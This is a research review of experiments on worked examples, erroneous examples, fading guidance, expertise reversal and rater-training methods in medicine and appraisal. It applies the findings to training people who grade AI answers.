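Bichler and colleagues scored both groups' written justifications, giving three points for a complete claim backed by facts from the case and one point for the same claim without them. The example group averaged 15.9 out of 54, and the other group 13.6. The researchers estimated that, for students with average prior knowledge, examples added 0.43 points on a 26-point test by improving their explanations. The estimate was 0.63 points for students who knew less at the start, and not reliably above zero for those who knew more.

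The same researchers had found no such route in their 2016 data, although the example group learned more there too. Those data came from only 74 students and three practice problems. A small effect is easy to miss with so few students, and three problems measure how well someone explains less precisely than six do. Bichler and colleagues therefore trust the newer result more. But the other explanations they had suggested for the earlier result remain possible. Students may benefit mainly from seeing how to break a vague problem into steps, or from comparing new problems with the solved ones, whether or not they explain anything well.

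The newer result is fragile. Bichler and colleagues say that even 115 students are too few for this kind of analysis, and the indirect effect through explanations was no longer statistically significant when they accounted for students' ability to switch between tasks. Random assignment also determined only who saw examples, so a keen student may write better justifications and learn more without one causing the other.

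Based on this result, Bichler and colleagues advise teachers to combine examples with prompts for students who know little. Learning and the Brain draws nearly the opposite lesson from the mathematics results, that prompts might help students with good prior knowledge. The two findings are compatible because the studies tested different things. All of Bichler's students had to give explanations, so the experiment could show that examples lead to better explanations, but not that asking for explanations helps. An experiment to test whether asking helps would give all trainees the same worked judgements and ask only half of them for reasons.

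In the meantime, a designer who asks trainees for reasons should arrange for someone to read them, because a prompt is of little use if it reinforces a trainee's mistake. This takes work; two researchers on the statistics experiment needed two to five rounds of scoring, discussion and rule revision before their agreement reached a kappa of 0.6 on every part of the scoring scheme.

### Examples that contain mistakes

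Raters and red-teamers look for other people's errors, so it seems natural to train them on examples that contain mistakes. Psychologists call a worked solution with at least one wrong step an erroneous example. Such examples may make learners think harder, because they can't just accept the solution, and may teach them which methods to avoid.

In *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025) combined 177 results from 42 papers and found that erroneous examples had a small average benefit (g = 0.136). The average learner given erroneous examples did better than about 55% of the comparison group. Learners benefited more when they got an explanation of the error or were prompted to explain it themselves.

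In the mathematics studies that Barbieri and colleagues analysed, by contrast, correct examples alone had larger effects than erroneous examples, whether the erroneous ones were shown alone or with correct ones. The two results need not conflict, because Alemdag and colleagues compared erroneous examples with either correct examples or problem solving. Suppose that correct examples beat problem solving by 0.48 and erroneous examples beat it by 0.30, which puts erroneous examples 0.18 behind correct ones. If two thirds of the comparisons were with problem solving and a third with correct examples, the average would favour erroneous examples by 0.14. Erroneous examples could therefore show a small positive average effect even if correct examples were better.

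The two analyses are harder to reconcile with experiments that tested mixtures directly. *The influence of the order and congruency of correct and erroneous worked examples* (Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues, 2022) lists seven studies that compared a mixture of correct and erroneous examples with correct ones alone. The mixture produced better results in six, especially where the researchers told students to compare the two solutions. Comparisons within one experiment are better evidence than Barbieri's comparison between studies, though a count of studies doesn't measure the size of the benefit. A mixture with the errors explained seems a reasonable choice for raters, perhaps after a few correct examples, since some studies found that mixtures help only learners who already know something about the subject.

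For raters, however, "erroneous example" could mean either a bad AI answer or a bad judgment of an answer. The mould question contains a dangerous answer, but an expert's verdict on it is a correct example of judging. An erroneous example of judging would show a rater who picks answer A for its numbered list and never connects step 2 with step 6. This is the closer match to the experiments, which had students learn to solve problems from faulty solutions. A course that shows many bad AI answers, all expertly judged, does not use erroneous examples in this sense.

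Wesenberg and colleagues also tested whether correct or erroneous examples should come first. They taught 83 university students three shortcuts for multiplication and division that none of them could use beforehand. For each shortcut, students read an explanation and then saw a correct and an erroneous example, in either order, with up to two minutes per page. The order did not significantly affect test scores. Students who saw the erroneous example first rated the material more demanding, averaging 34 on a scale from 6 to 42, compared with 31 for the others. For two of the three shortcuts, students who gave higher ratings tended to score lower on the final test, which is some reason to put correct examples first.

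Students who saw the erroneous examples first did estimate their own performance more accurately. Both groups underestimated their final test scores, but this group was off by 12 percentage points and the other by 23. This could matter for raters who have to decide when to ask for a second opinion. However, it is only one experiment, and overconfidence is more worrying than underconfidence in a rater who has forgotten part of a rule.

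A heading also told the students which examples were wrong, whereas raters have to notice errors in answers that look fine. Erroneous examples might help more with noticing errors than with calculation, but this experiment tested only calculation.

### Tests on the same day, with known answers

Most of these experiments test people soon after they study. The statistics students practised and took the final test in the same session, and even the "delayed" problems in the experiment on order came at the end of a single sitting. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* found much less evidence that explaining examples helps students in ordinary classrooms or improves what they remember later. A trainee rater may study the bleach example on Monday and not see another dangerous combination for three weeks, and a test that Monday afternoon wouldn't show whether she will still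 look for one.

The problems also had known answers, or at least a marking scheme. That suits items like the February question. It is less clear what a worked example teaches when two careful people could reasonably prefer different responses. If an expert explains why a brisk reply is better than a warm one, trainees may start to choose brisk replies and so agree with the expert more often. A test scored against the expert's choices can't show whether they have become better judges or have just picked up the expert's taste.

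## Experiments on fading guidance and on experienced learners

Raters eventually have to judge without a worked judgement beside them, so a course has to take that help away. The algebra experiments took it away abruptly, by having students study a solved problem and then solve a whole one themselves. Fading removes the worked-out steps a few at a time, until the learner does the entire task alone.

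### Backward and forward fading

Suppose a project divides each comparison into four steps:

1. Find the worst fault in each answer.
2. Decide whether each fault is major or minor.
3. Apply the rule for weighing faults against other qualities.
4. Choose the better answer.

The worked judgement of the mould question would fill in all four steps, from the dangerous combination in answer A and the forgotten window in answer B to the verdict in favour of B. Ana then gets four more pairs of answers, each with fewer steps filled in. Backward fading removes the last step first, and forward fading removes the first step first.

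| Item | Backward fading | Forward fading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana reads steps 1–4 | Ana reads steps 1–4 |
| 2 | Reads 1–3, does 4 | Does 1, reads 2–4 |
| 3 | Reads 1–2, does 3–4 | Does 1–2, reads 3–4 |
| 4 | Reads 1, does 2–4 | Does 1–3, reads 4 |
| 5 | Does 1–4 | Does 1–4 |

After each attempt, Ana sees the correct version of the step. In forward fading, the steps have to appear one at a time, or she could read ahead to step 2 and find the fault named there.

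The order could matter a lot for raters. Step 4 is trivial for anyone who has the first three steps, and step 1, looking for faults, is probably the hardest. Backward fading would therefore start Ana on a very easy task and have her look for faults only once, on the fifth item, while forward fading would have her look for them four times.

### Gains on similar problems

*From Studying Examples to Solving Problems* (Renkl, Atkinson and Maier, 2000) compared fading with pairs of problems, one solved and one unsolved. Maier, a schoolteacher, taught a physics lesson to two ninth-grade classes in the lowest track of German schools. Students worked out in three steps what it costs to run an electrical device. The class of 20 had backward fading and the class of 15 had the pairs. Both classes had to supply half of the steps themselves.

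Two days later, the fading class averaged 79% on near transfer (problems with the same structure but new stories and numbers), compared with 62% for the other class. On far transfer (problems with a different structure), the fading class averaged 36% and the other class 21%, but that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had not assigned students to the classes at random, and Maier knew which class they expected to do better.

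They therefore ran a laboratory experiment and randomly assigned 54 psychology students to forward fading or pairs. In a typical problem, a photographer blurs 40% of his pictures and, independently, forgets the flash in 10%, and students had to find the chance that a picture is flawless (0.6 × 0.9, or 54%). A near-transfer problem had the same structure but involved bread rolls that a baker's assistant might burn or forget to salt. In a far-transfer problem, students had to find the chance that a traffic light is green in the morning and not in the evening.

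The fading group averaged 54% on near transfer and the other group 44%, a significant difference once the researchers adjusted for prior knowledge. On far transfer the fading group scored slightly lower, 39% against 43%, which could easily be chance. Both groups spent about half an hour on the lesson. If this carries over to raters, fading might help Ana judge further answers that contain a dangerous step, but not an answer whose only fault is a missing warning.

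Students in the fading group also made fewer mistakes during practice, getting 66% of their steps right compared with 52%. When Renkl and colleagues took this into account, the advantage on near transfer disappeared, and they concluded that fading works by helping learners avoid errors. This is plausible, but the evidence for it has two weaknesses. First, under forward fading, students attempted the first step of a problem three times as often as the last, while students with pairs attempted every step equally often. If the first steps were easier, the fading group would have made fewer mistakes for that reason alone. Second, students who understand the material better will make fewer mistakes and score higher on the test, even if avoiding mistakes doesn't help them learn.

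Learners who avoid errors may still not think about why a step is right, which they need to do for far transfer. Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill therefore added prompts that asked learners to identify the principle behind each worked-out step. In two experiments reported in *Transitioning From Studying Examples to Solving Problems* (2003), combining fading with these prompts had medium to large effects on near and far transfer, without taking more time. In the mathematics studies that Barbieri and colleagues analysed, examples with prompts had done worse than examples without. The results may differ because Atkinson's prompts asked for a specific principle. An equivalent prompt would ask Ana to name the rule that justifies step 3.

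### Which step to remove first

The first two fading experiments can't show which order of fading is better, since they also differed in students, subject and setting. Direct comparisons have produced different results. Moreno, Reisslein and Ozogul (2009), in *Optimizing Worked-Example Instruction in Electrical Engineering*, describe a later experiment by Renkl's group in which both orders worked better than example-problem pairs, and backward fading had the stronger effect on far transfer. In another experiment, published in 2004, the order made no difference, and students learned most about whichever principles they had to apply themselves.

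Experiments on electrical circuits favoured forward fading. Suppose a student has to find the total resistance of a 16-ohm speaker and an 8-ohm speaker connected in parallel to a 6-volt battery. The student divides the voltage by each resistance to get the two currents (0.375 and 0.75 amps), adds them (1.125 amps), and divides the voltage by the sum (about 5.3 ohms). Moreno, Reisslein and Delgoda (2006), in *Toward a Fundamental Understanding of Worked Example Instruction*, gave 99 engineering students one solved problem of this kind and then three more under different conditions, with about 20 students in each condition. On a near-transfer test scored out of 12, students averaged 11.1 with forward fading and 7.6 with backward fading. Students who solved every step themselves, with feedback after each one, averaged 10.2.

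The 2009 experiment, with 232 students, had a similar outcome. Forward fading and solving every step each led to better near transfer than backward fading, but none of the three did better than the others on far transfer.

Moreno and colleagues think backward fading did badly because the problems were easy. More than 60% of the students in the larger experiment got perfect near-transfer scores, and students who could already do the first steps would have gained little from reading them. The researchers had predicted this result from studies of how people learn sequences of movements, in which backward practice did worst when the sequence was easy but not when it was hard. But they did not vary the difficulty of the circuits, so their explanation is untested. Students' difficulty ratings did not differ between conditions in either experiment, so there is no sign that fading reduced cognitive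 load.

Backward fading worked much better when students who got a step wrong on their first attempt were shown the original solved problem again, with that step highlighted, and then allowed to retry. In the 2006 experiment, Moreno and colleagues found that students given this feedback averaged 10.8 on near transfer and 8.4 on far transfer. The far-transfer average was 4.3 with ordinary backward fading and 5.1 with forward fading. In the larger experiment, the feedback also improved both near and far transfer compared with ordinary backward fading. Because these students got both a second look at the example and a second attempt, we can't tell from these experiments which of the two mattered. A rater course could easily provide both. If Ana misses a dangerous combination in a later item, the program could show her steps 2 and 6 of the mould answer and ask her to look again.

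The evidence doesn't settle which order is best for raters. The 2004 result suggests that trainees should often do the step they most need to learn, which for Ana is finding the fault. Renkl and colleagues also suggested testing an order that removes the easiest step first. In the four-step comparison, that would probably look like backward fading, and Ana would need extra items at the end on which she finds the faults herself.

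### Fading at the learner's own pace

A fixed schedule for fading guidance will be too fast for some learners and too slow for others. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, describes an experiment in which engineering students had a step removed with either every example or every second one. Students who knew little about circuits remembered much more with the slower schedule (effect size 1.30), while those who knew more did better with the faster one (effect size 0.47).

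It is less clear whether backward fading itself is bad for people who already know a lot. A 2006 experiment on circuits compared it with pairs of solved and unsolved problems. Moreno and colleagues write that backward fading led to significantly lower near transfer among students with high prior knowledge. But Kalyuga reports that in the same experiment, more knowledgeable students did better with fading, by 0.26, and less knowledgeable students did better with pairs, by 0.28. Either one account is wrong or the two refer to different measures, so a course designer shouldn't rely on either.

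To set the pace for each person, a teacher or program has to find out quickly what they know. Kalyuga and Sweller developed a test that shows a problem briefly and asks only for the first step towards a solution. A beginner gives a small step, while someone with more experience skips several. In algebra, geometry and arithmetic word problems, scores on these tests correlated with scores on ordinary tests at up to 0.92, and the quick tests took as little as a fifth of the time. Students whose algebra tutorial used the quick tests to decide how many steps to leave worked out gained more than students whose lessons did not adapt, with an effect size of 0.46.

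In *The Expertise Reversal Effect and Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving*, Salden, Aleven and colleagues (2010) compared three versions of a computer tutor, first in a laboratory and then in a classroom. In the standard version, students solved problems with the tutor's help. The second version added worked examples and faded them on a fixed schedule, and the third faded them according to how well each student understood them. Students learned most with the third version in both settings. In rater training, a computer can easily check whether Ana classified a fault as major, but a person or an AI judge would need to check her written explanation of the fault.

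Guidance seems best adapted to learners' prior knowledge. *Does working memory moderate the effect of fading on math performance?* reports an experiment in which 114 sixth-graders did geometry homework under four conditions. Fading led to the largest gains, and its effect depended on students' prior knowledge of the subject but not on their working memory. This agrees with the studies of worked examples in statistics.

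### When guidance starts to hinder

Expertise reversal is the finding that guidance which helps novices can hinder people who already know the subject. The usual explanation is redundancy, meaning that the guidance repeats what these learners already know.

In the clearest tests, Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller trained the same people over several weeks and compared teaching methods at different stages. In a 1998 experiment, some learners studied electrical wiring diagrams with explanations written on them, and others studied only the diagrams. Kalyuga reports that the explanations helped beginners a great deal, with an effect size of 1.67 on a test of operation and troubleshooting. After the training, the group with bare diagrams did better, with an effect size of 0.44. In a 2001 experiment on programming relay circuits, the advantage of worked examples over problem solving fell from 0.90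 to 0.23. In another experiment, the examples group started 0.26 behind, because the trainees had some familiarity with the task, and ended 0.75 behind.

Following the same people matters because students who know more about a subject may also be more able or more motivated. But these experiments had only 17 to 38 people at each stage, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Most other studies compared different people, and many found only part of the pattern. In a 2004 experiment on coordinate geometry, worked examples helped less knowledgeable students by 1.20 and put more knowledgeable ones behind by 0.36, though *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (2024) notes that the second difference was not statistically significant. Kalyuga says such partial reversals are more common than full ones. That leaves open whether guidance usually harms experienced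 learners or just stops helping them.

A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined 60 studies with 176 effect sizes. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, more guidance helped learners with little prior knowledge (d = 0.505) and hindered those with a lot (d = −0.428). These effect sizes mean that the average novice with more guidance did better than about 69% of novices with less, and the average experienced learner with less guidance did better than about 67% of those with more.

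A project that has to give everyone the same course can use these figures to decide how much guidance to include. If the two effects apply to its trainees, and novices' scores vary about as much as experts' scores, more guidance raises the average score as long as novices make up at least 46% of the group (0.428 divided by the sum of the two effects). So a project that mostly hires beginners should err on the side of too much help. The eLearning Coach, a website about training design, notes that in the meta-analysis giving help to novices had a stronger effect than withholding it from experts.

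But the studies behind the two averages vary a lot. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. Studies of expertise reversal also cover many kinds of help besides worked examples. In one study Kalyuga reviews, fifth-graders understood a text better when definitions appeared directly above unfamiliar words, while university students did better with a glossary at the end.

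The best kind of exercise may change with experience too. In *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples*, Tithi, Tian and colleagues (2026) had 155 computer science students practise logical proofs with one of three kinds of example. Some read complete proofs, some filled in missing steps using hints, and some had to find and fix mistakes. Both active groups did better on the final test than the students who only read. Filling in steps helped students with little prior knowledge, and fixing mistakes helped those with more. The wrong steps were unmarked, so the exercise is closer to rating than the multiplication experiment by Wesenberg and colleagues. However, a logical proof has strict rules, and a comparison of two answers usually doesn't.

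### Law and clinical reasoning

In less structured subjects, advanced students may keep benefiting from worked examples. In *The worked example and expertise reversal effect in less structured tasks*, Nievelstein, van Gog and colleagues (2013) taught novice and advanced law students to reason about cases. Students received worked examples, a description of the general steps, both, or neither. The examples helped both groups, even though the advanced students knew significantly more at the start.

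Nievelstein and colleagues suggest that such skills take longer to learn. *Learning law* (Nievelstein, 2009) gives some reason to believe this. Nievelstein asked 24 first-year and 24 third-year students in the Netherlands what they found difficult about legal cases. 87% of the first-years and 94% of the third-years mentioned difficulty with the exact meaning of legal concepts. Only 30% of the first-years mentioned difficulty using sources such as legal codes, compared with 89% of the third-years. The third-years may have reported more difficulty because they were working on harder cases or had become more aware of what they didn't know. But they were clearly not experts yet, so the experiment with law students doesn't rule out that examples would hinder a practising judge.

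The evidence from clinical reasoning is less direct. Montpetit-Tourangeau, Dyer and colleagues (2017), in *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy*, had 61 students study worked examples of how to choose an electrical treatment for patients with weak muscles or movement problems. After each example, some students studied a finished diagram of the relevant concepts and others completed a partial one. Completing the diagram led to better near and far transfer for both novice and advanced students. Because all the students had examples, the study can't show whether the advanced ones needed them. Montpetit-Tourangeau and colleagues do cite an earlier study of clinical cases in which examples helped both novice and advanced students.

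Difficulty might explain the exceptions better than subject matter. Kalyuga describes an experiment in which students used a simulation of how gases behave, and some saw extra pictures, such as burners to show temperature. When the lesson covered two variables at a time, the pictures helped students who knew little and hindered those who knew more, but when it covered all three together, the pictures helped both groups. Even knowledgeable students may need guidance while a task is still hard for them.

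### Is a chemist a novice?

How soon a rater outgrows worked judgements probably depends on the task. Grading a summary of the landlord's notice is more like the circuit problems. It takes three yes-or-no decisions, and a trainee might need no examples after a few dozen items. The mould question is closer to a legal case, because Ana has to consult a written code, weigh several considerations, and apply terms whose meaning depends on context. A "major fault" in cleaning advice is different from one in a poem, just as ownership in Dutch law involves different rights and duties for a pet than for a building. Examples should therefore stay useful for longer on tasks like this, especially if the topics keep changing.

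The effect is weaker in language subjects, which suggests that for choices between two tones of voice, a designer needn't hurry to remove the examples to avoid hindering experienced raters. The examples could still teach them one expert's taste.

Some projects hire chemists to judge answers about chemistry. Kalyuga uses "expertise" to mean fluency in a specific kind of task, so even a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* also distinguishes this from high-level professional expertise. By that definition, a chemist who has never seen the rubric is an expert at spotting that vinegar and bleach are dangerous together but a novice at applying the rule on page 15. She doesn't need the danger explained, but she should see how an expert rater weighs it against clarity and completeness.

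An experiment with only 20 students, described in Kalyuga's review, supports teaching the two kinds of knowledge separately to people who lack both. Among the 8 students who were new to spreadsheets, those who learned to use them first were better at learning mathematics with them. Students who already knew spreadsheets did better when they learned more about them and the mathematics together. This suggests teaching Ana the household chemistry before she has to apply the rubric to it, while the chemist can start with comparisons about chemistry straight away.

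Professional knowledge can also interfere with training. Kalyuga notes that experts may have to make an effort to reconcile what they are taught with their own well-established ideas. The chemist might mark answer B down for not naming the gas, which a specialist would want to know but the guideline may not require. The project could detect this with a version of the first-step test, showing her a new pair of answers for a minute and asking what decides the comparison. If she names a fault and the rule that makes it decisive, she can probably skip the remaining examples. If she starts correcting the chemical terminology, she should see a few more.

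## Trials of rater training in medicine, workplaces and examinations

Most of the experiments described so far taught people to solve problems. Employers and medical schools, like AI developers, have to train people to score someone else's work. Psychologists have tested ways to train managers to appraise their staff, and medical educators have tested ways to train doctors to examine students. None of these trials involved AI outputs, but most compared trained raters with untrained or less trained ones, and many checked the scores against those of experts.

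### A frame-of-reference session

Frame-of-reference training is the best-studied method. In *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019) credit it to the psychologists Bernardin and Buckley, who wanted raters to share one idea of what good and poor performance look like.

Suppose a project uses it to teach Ana and four other trainees to grade answers from 1 to 7 for safety, clarity and completeness. The trainer first explains what each quality covers and what sort of answer earns a 2, a 4 or a 6. Everyone then reads the answer about mould, which uses vinegar in step 2 and bleach in step 6, and scores it alone. Ana gives it 5 for safety, and the others give it 6, 5, 3 and 1. The trainer writes the five scores on a board, then reveals the expert score of 1 and the reason for it. In the discussion, Ana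 realises that she checked each step for danger but never checked the steps together. The trainee who gave a 6 admits that he stopped reading at step 4. The group then scores another answer.

The session resembles a worked example in that trainees get an expert's verdict with reasons, but they have to commit to a score before they see the verdict. Cognitive load theory gives some reason to worry about this order, since a novice may use up her working memory searching for faults. But the order also shows Ana where her own standard differs from the expert's, which she might miss if she read the verdict first and simply agreed with it.

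A little evidence supports having trainees score a performance before they see the expert score. *Rater training*, a study that separated the components of frame-of-reference training, found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy. In interviews with 16 medical examiners, Edwards and others found that examiners engaged less with a sample performance when they already knew the expert panel's score. But the examiners already knew how to examine, and neither result shows what is best for someone who has never seen the rubric. A cautious designer could begin with one or two worked judgements, then have trainees score before seeing the expert score.

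### Warning raters about their errors

An older approach, rater-error training, teaches people about common errors in judgement. One is halo, in which a general impression affects every score, so that a rater who likes answer A's tidy list gives it high marks for accuracy as well as clarity. Another is leniency, or scoring everything too high. Latham, Wexley and Pursell, in *Training Managers to Minimize Rating Errors in the Observation of Behavior*, trained managers to avoid halo, first impressions and similar errors, and tested them six months later on videotaped job candidates. Such programmes often reduced these errors.

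However, researchers usually measured halo by how similar a rater's scores for one person were across qualities, and some people do perform poorly on every quality. Suppose experts give an AI answer 2 for safety, 2 for clarity and 2 for completeness. A trainee who has just heard a lecture on halo gives it 1, 2 and 4 to avoid looking careless. By this measure she shows less halo than the experts, but two of her three scores are wrong. This may be why Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, found that training reduced halo without improving accuracy.

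Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 students to error training, accuracy training, a mixture of both, or no training, with 27 in each group. Her accuracy training was essentially a frame-of-reference session. Each programme lasted about an hour and a half and used the same two practice videos. Straight afterwards, the students watched six more videos of managers talking to a problem employee, and scored each manager on five qualities from 1 to 7. Pulakos compared their scores with the average scores of 14 experts. The correlations below are converted from the transformed averages she reports.

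| Training | Average distance from expert score | Correlation with expert scores | Average score relative to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 0.68 | +0.27 |
| Error training | 1.22 | 0.77 | +0.38 |
| Accuracy training | 0.92 | 0.84 | −0.01 |
| Both | 1.06 | 0.77 | −0.03 |

Accuracy training clearly did best. It also removed the students' leniency, which error training did not do. Error training made students spread their scores more widely and improved the correlation with the experts' scores, but it did not bring the two sets of scores significantly closer.

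Adding error training to accuracy training significantly lowered the correlation, so it seems to have done some harm. Several students in the mixed group said they had deliberately spread out their scores to "avoid the errors", although they would have preferred to score some managers more evenly. These students also had to take in twice as much material in the same time, and Pulakos could not tell which explained the lower correlation. In a pretest, she had found that students couldn't absorb seven qualities in one session, so she had cut the list to five.

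Even accuracy training improved scores on only three of the five qualities: running the interview, resolving conflict and developing the employee. It did not improve scores on building rapport or motivating. Pulakos suggests that the scales for the first three described more specific behaviour, such as setting up a development programme for the employee. If she is right, a session would teach Ana to grade safety more easily than warmth, because she can tie safety to particular faults.

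### Teaching raters to observe, and the average effects

A third kind of training, observation training, aims to help raters notice and remember what someone does, for instance by taking notes. Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, covered all these methods and a fourth, performance dimension training. This teaches raters what each quality on the scale means but not how experts score samples. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report the main figures from the meta-analysis. Frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations, so the average trained rater was more accurate than about 80% of untrained ones. Observation training improved rating accuracy by 0.77 standard deviations and observation accuracy by 0.49, but few studies had tested it. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*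 concludes from three earlier studies that error training has virtually no effect on accuracy.

Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, repeated the analysis for frame-of-reference training with more than four times as many studies. The average effect fell to 0.50, which still makes the average trained rater more accurate than about 69% of untrained ones. This is the better estimate because it draws on more studies, although the two analyses also measured accuracy differently.

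Roch and colleagues found that training improves some kinds of accuracy more than others. One of the two that improved most was differential accuracy, the correlation in the table above. It measures whether a rater's scores rise and fall with the experts' scores, regardless of their level. If experts give three answers 3, 5 and 7 and Ana gives them 2, 4 and 6, her differential accuracy is perfect although every score is one point too low. Her low scores would do no harm in preference labeling, where only the order counts, but in output grading they could fail an answer that deserves to pass.

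Rosales Sánchez and colleagues ran their own comparison with 85 psychology students, who scored a fictional office worker on video before training, a few days later and after a month. Students who learned about common biases improved from 2.7 to 7.7 out of 10 on a test about biases, but their ratings came no closer to the experts'. Students with frame-of-reference training started an average of 0.6 points from the experts' score on a nine-point scale and were 0.2 points away after a month. The untrained group's gap went from 0.9 to 0.8.

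Observation training gave no advantage in this study. Students watched an 18-minute film and then said which of 155 events had happened in it. Every group, including the untrained one, improved each time, probably because they all saw the same film three times.

A fourth group, which studied all the material, did about as well as the frame-of-reference group. A similar group in a second study of 42 employees did too, which suggests that material on rating errors does no harm if there is enough time for it. But the courses ranged from two to thirteen hours and people joined groups according to their availability, so comparisons between them are rough. All three tests also showed the same five working days in a different order, so we don't know whether trainees would have rated another worker more accurately.

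The memory part of observation training probably matters less for most AI evaluation, because Ana can scroll back to step 2, while raters who watched the videos had to remember what the managers did. Memory training might matter more when she has to judge a long record of what an AI agent did over several hours.

### Examiners in medicine

Medical schools commonly test practical skills with an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Students move through a series of stations, and at each one an examiner watches and scores them on a task, such as taking a patient's history. In *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026) found 20 studies of examiner training for such tests. Nearly all the studies that tried to align examiners' scoring used frame-of-reference methods. The results were much less encouraging than the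 average results from performance appraisal. Some studies found modest improvements in accuracy or agreement, and others found little change or only stricter marking.

The most favourable result comes from a small randomised trial in Japan. Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, recruited 36 physical therapists with 5 to 20 years' clinical experience who had never examined in an OSCE. The therapists scored videos of a student testing the strength of a patient's hip muscles, on 15 items worth 0, 1 or 2 points each. Half then attended two 90-minute online sessions, while the others studied the rubric on their own. The researchers measured accuracy with a weighted kappa, which compares each therapist's scores with the correct ones and penalises a one-point error less than a two-point error.

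| Group | Before | After | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, trained | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| All, self-study | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Started below 0.6, trained | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Started below 0.6, self-study | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Started at 0.6 or above, trained | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Started at 0.6 or above, self-study | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The trained group was significantly more accurate at both later tests. However, it had started slightly ahead, and the two groups' changes over time did not differ significantly across all 36 therapists, only among the 25 who had started below 0.6. The other 11 showed no gain, which fits the research on experienced learners, though 11 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Watari and colleagues suggest that the videos limited everyone's accuracy, because viewers cannot see how hard a student is pressing on a leg.

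The result after a month is weaker evidence than it looks, because the trained group had rewatched and discussed two of the three test videos during the sessions and may have remembered the discussion. The test straight after training is a fairer comparison because it used three new videos.

In a 2014 study by Weitz and others, which Thampy and colleagues summarise, 21 physicians scored videos of 242 medical students performing a physical examination. Some had attended a 90-minute workshop four days earlier, where they scored and discussed four videos of varying quality. They scored more strictly than the untrained physicians, but their scores were not measurably closer to an expert panel's. The workshop was half as long as the training in Japan, and the delay before scoring was longer. If the physicians were already fairly accurate, they may also have had little to gain, like the 11 therapists.

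Maniar likewise reports no significant effect of rater training in a randomised trial in which 47 surgeons rated trainees' suturing and knot-tying (*The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*).

The largest trial tested a session of about 35 minutes held just before scoring. Yeates, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the influence of video-based benchmarking (VBB) on examiner variability*, randomly assigned 171 examiners from 12 British medical schools to two groups. In the session, one group scored two videos of students discussing treatment with an asthma patient, saw an expert panel's scores and reasons after each, and talked about them for ten minutes. Both groups then scored two more students on the same task, one good and one whom the panel had narrowly failed.

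The session didn't make examiners' scores more alike overall or bring them closer to the panel's. But it made examiners more likely to fail the weak student, which 37% of the trained group did, compared with 21% of the others. Yeates and colleagues conclude that such sessions may be most useful near the pass mark. The trained examiners also failed the good student somewhat more often, in 11% of cases compared with 6%, though this difference could be chance. Simply making examiners stricter would also have produced more correct decisions about the weak student and fewer about the good one.

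### Eight hours on how to judge a medical study

Judging the quality of a medical trial from its written report is closer to grading AI outputs, because the rater reads a text, looks for particular faults and applies written rules. Reviewers often use the Cochrane risk of bias tool, which includes questions such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. For each question, they rate the risk of bias as low, high or unclear.

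da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of standardized training*, gave four doctoral students in physical therapy a one-hour lecture on the tool. They randomly chose two of them for further training, which took about eight hours including the lecture. These two got detailed decision rules, practised on ten papers, and discussed their judgements with an expert after the fifth and the tenth. The other two got only some optional reading. All four then judged 56 trials on six questions. Each pair settled its disagreements by discussion before the researchers compared its judgements with those of two experts.

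Across the six questions, the trained pair's kappa with the experts ranged from 0.41 to 0.90, and the other pair's ranged from 0.10 to 0.81. The trained pair agreed more with the experts on every question, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. The largest difference, 0.52, was on whether missing data might have distorted the results, which many reviewers consider the hardest question.

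Before discussion, the two trained students agreed with each other almost perfectly, with kappas from 0.93 to 1.00, compared with 0 to 0.38 for the other two students. One question was whether the people who measured the patients' results knew who had received which treatment. The trained students agreed with each other on this question for every trial, but their kappa with the experts was only 0.41. A project that measured only the students' agreement with each other would have missed this discrepancy.

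Each group had only two people, so the trained pair may already have been better at the job, and the large number of trials they judged doesn't rule this out. The experts used the same decision rules that the trained students had learned, and one of the experts had taught them. The results therefore show how well the students learned those rules, but not whether the rules identify biased trials.

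### Why some training works better

Thampy and colleagues found no consistent relationship between hours of training and results. In a 1980 study they summarise, examiners who had two and a half hours of training agreed no better two months later than those who had half an hour or none. In another, raters who had attended a three-hour workshop varied more in their scores than untrained ones. The 35-minute session had no overall effect, but Yeates and colleagues report that a six-hour programme by Kogan and others, spread over three months, moderately reduced differences between assessors. That programme, tested in the randomised trial *Can Rater Training Improve the Quality and Accuracy of Workplace-Based Assessment* (2022), combined performance dimension and frame-of-reference training.

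The spacing of training may matter more than the total hours. Yeates and colleagues suggest that one reason for the better result is that spreading six hours over three months gives people time to forget a standard and relearn it. Interviews with examiners also suggest that long sessions can overload people until they stop paying attention. This is plausible, but Kogan, Hatala and colleagues (2017), in *Guidelines*, list the effect of cognitive load on observers of clinical skills as an open question. They rate the evidence for training such observers as "moderate".

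Training also can't make raters more accurate than the expert scores it uses. In the trial with 171 examiners, the panel's score for the weak student was 15 out of 27, an average of individual scores that ranged from 10 to 21. This range overlapped with the scores for the good student, which ranged from 15 to 25. The examiners rated the weak student higher than the panel did, with an average of 18, and most of them passed the student, so an examiner who ignored the panel's verdict might have been right to do so.

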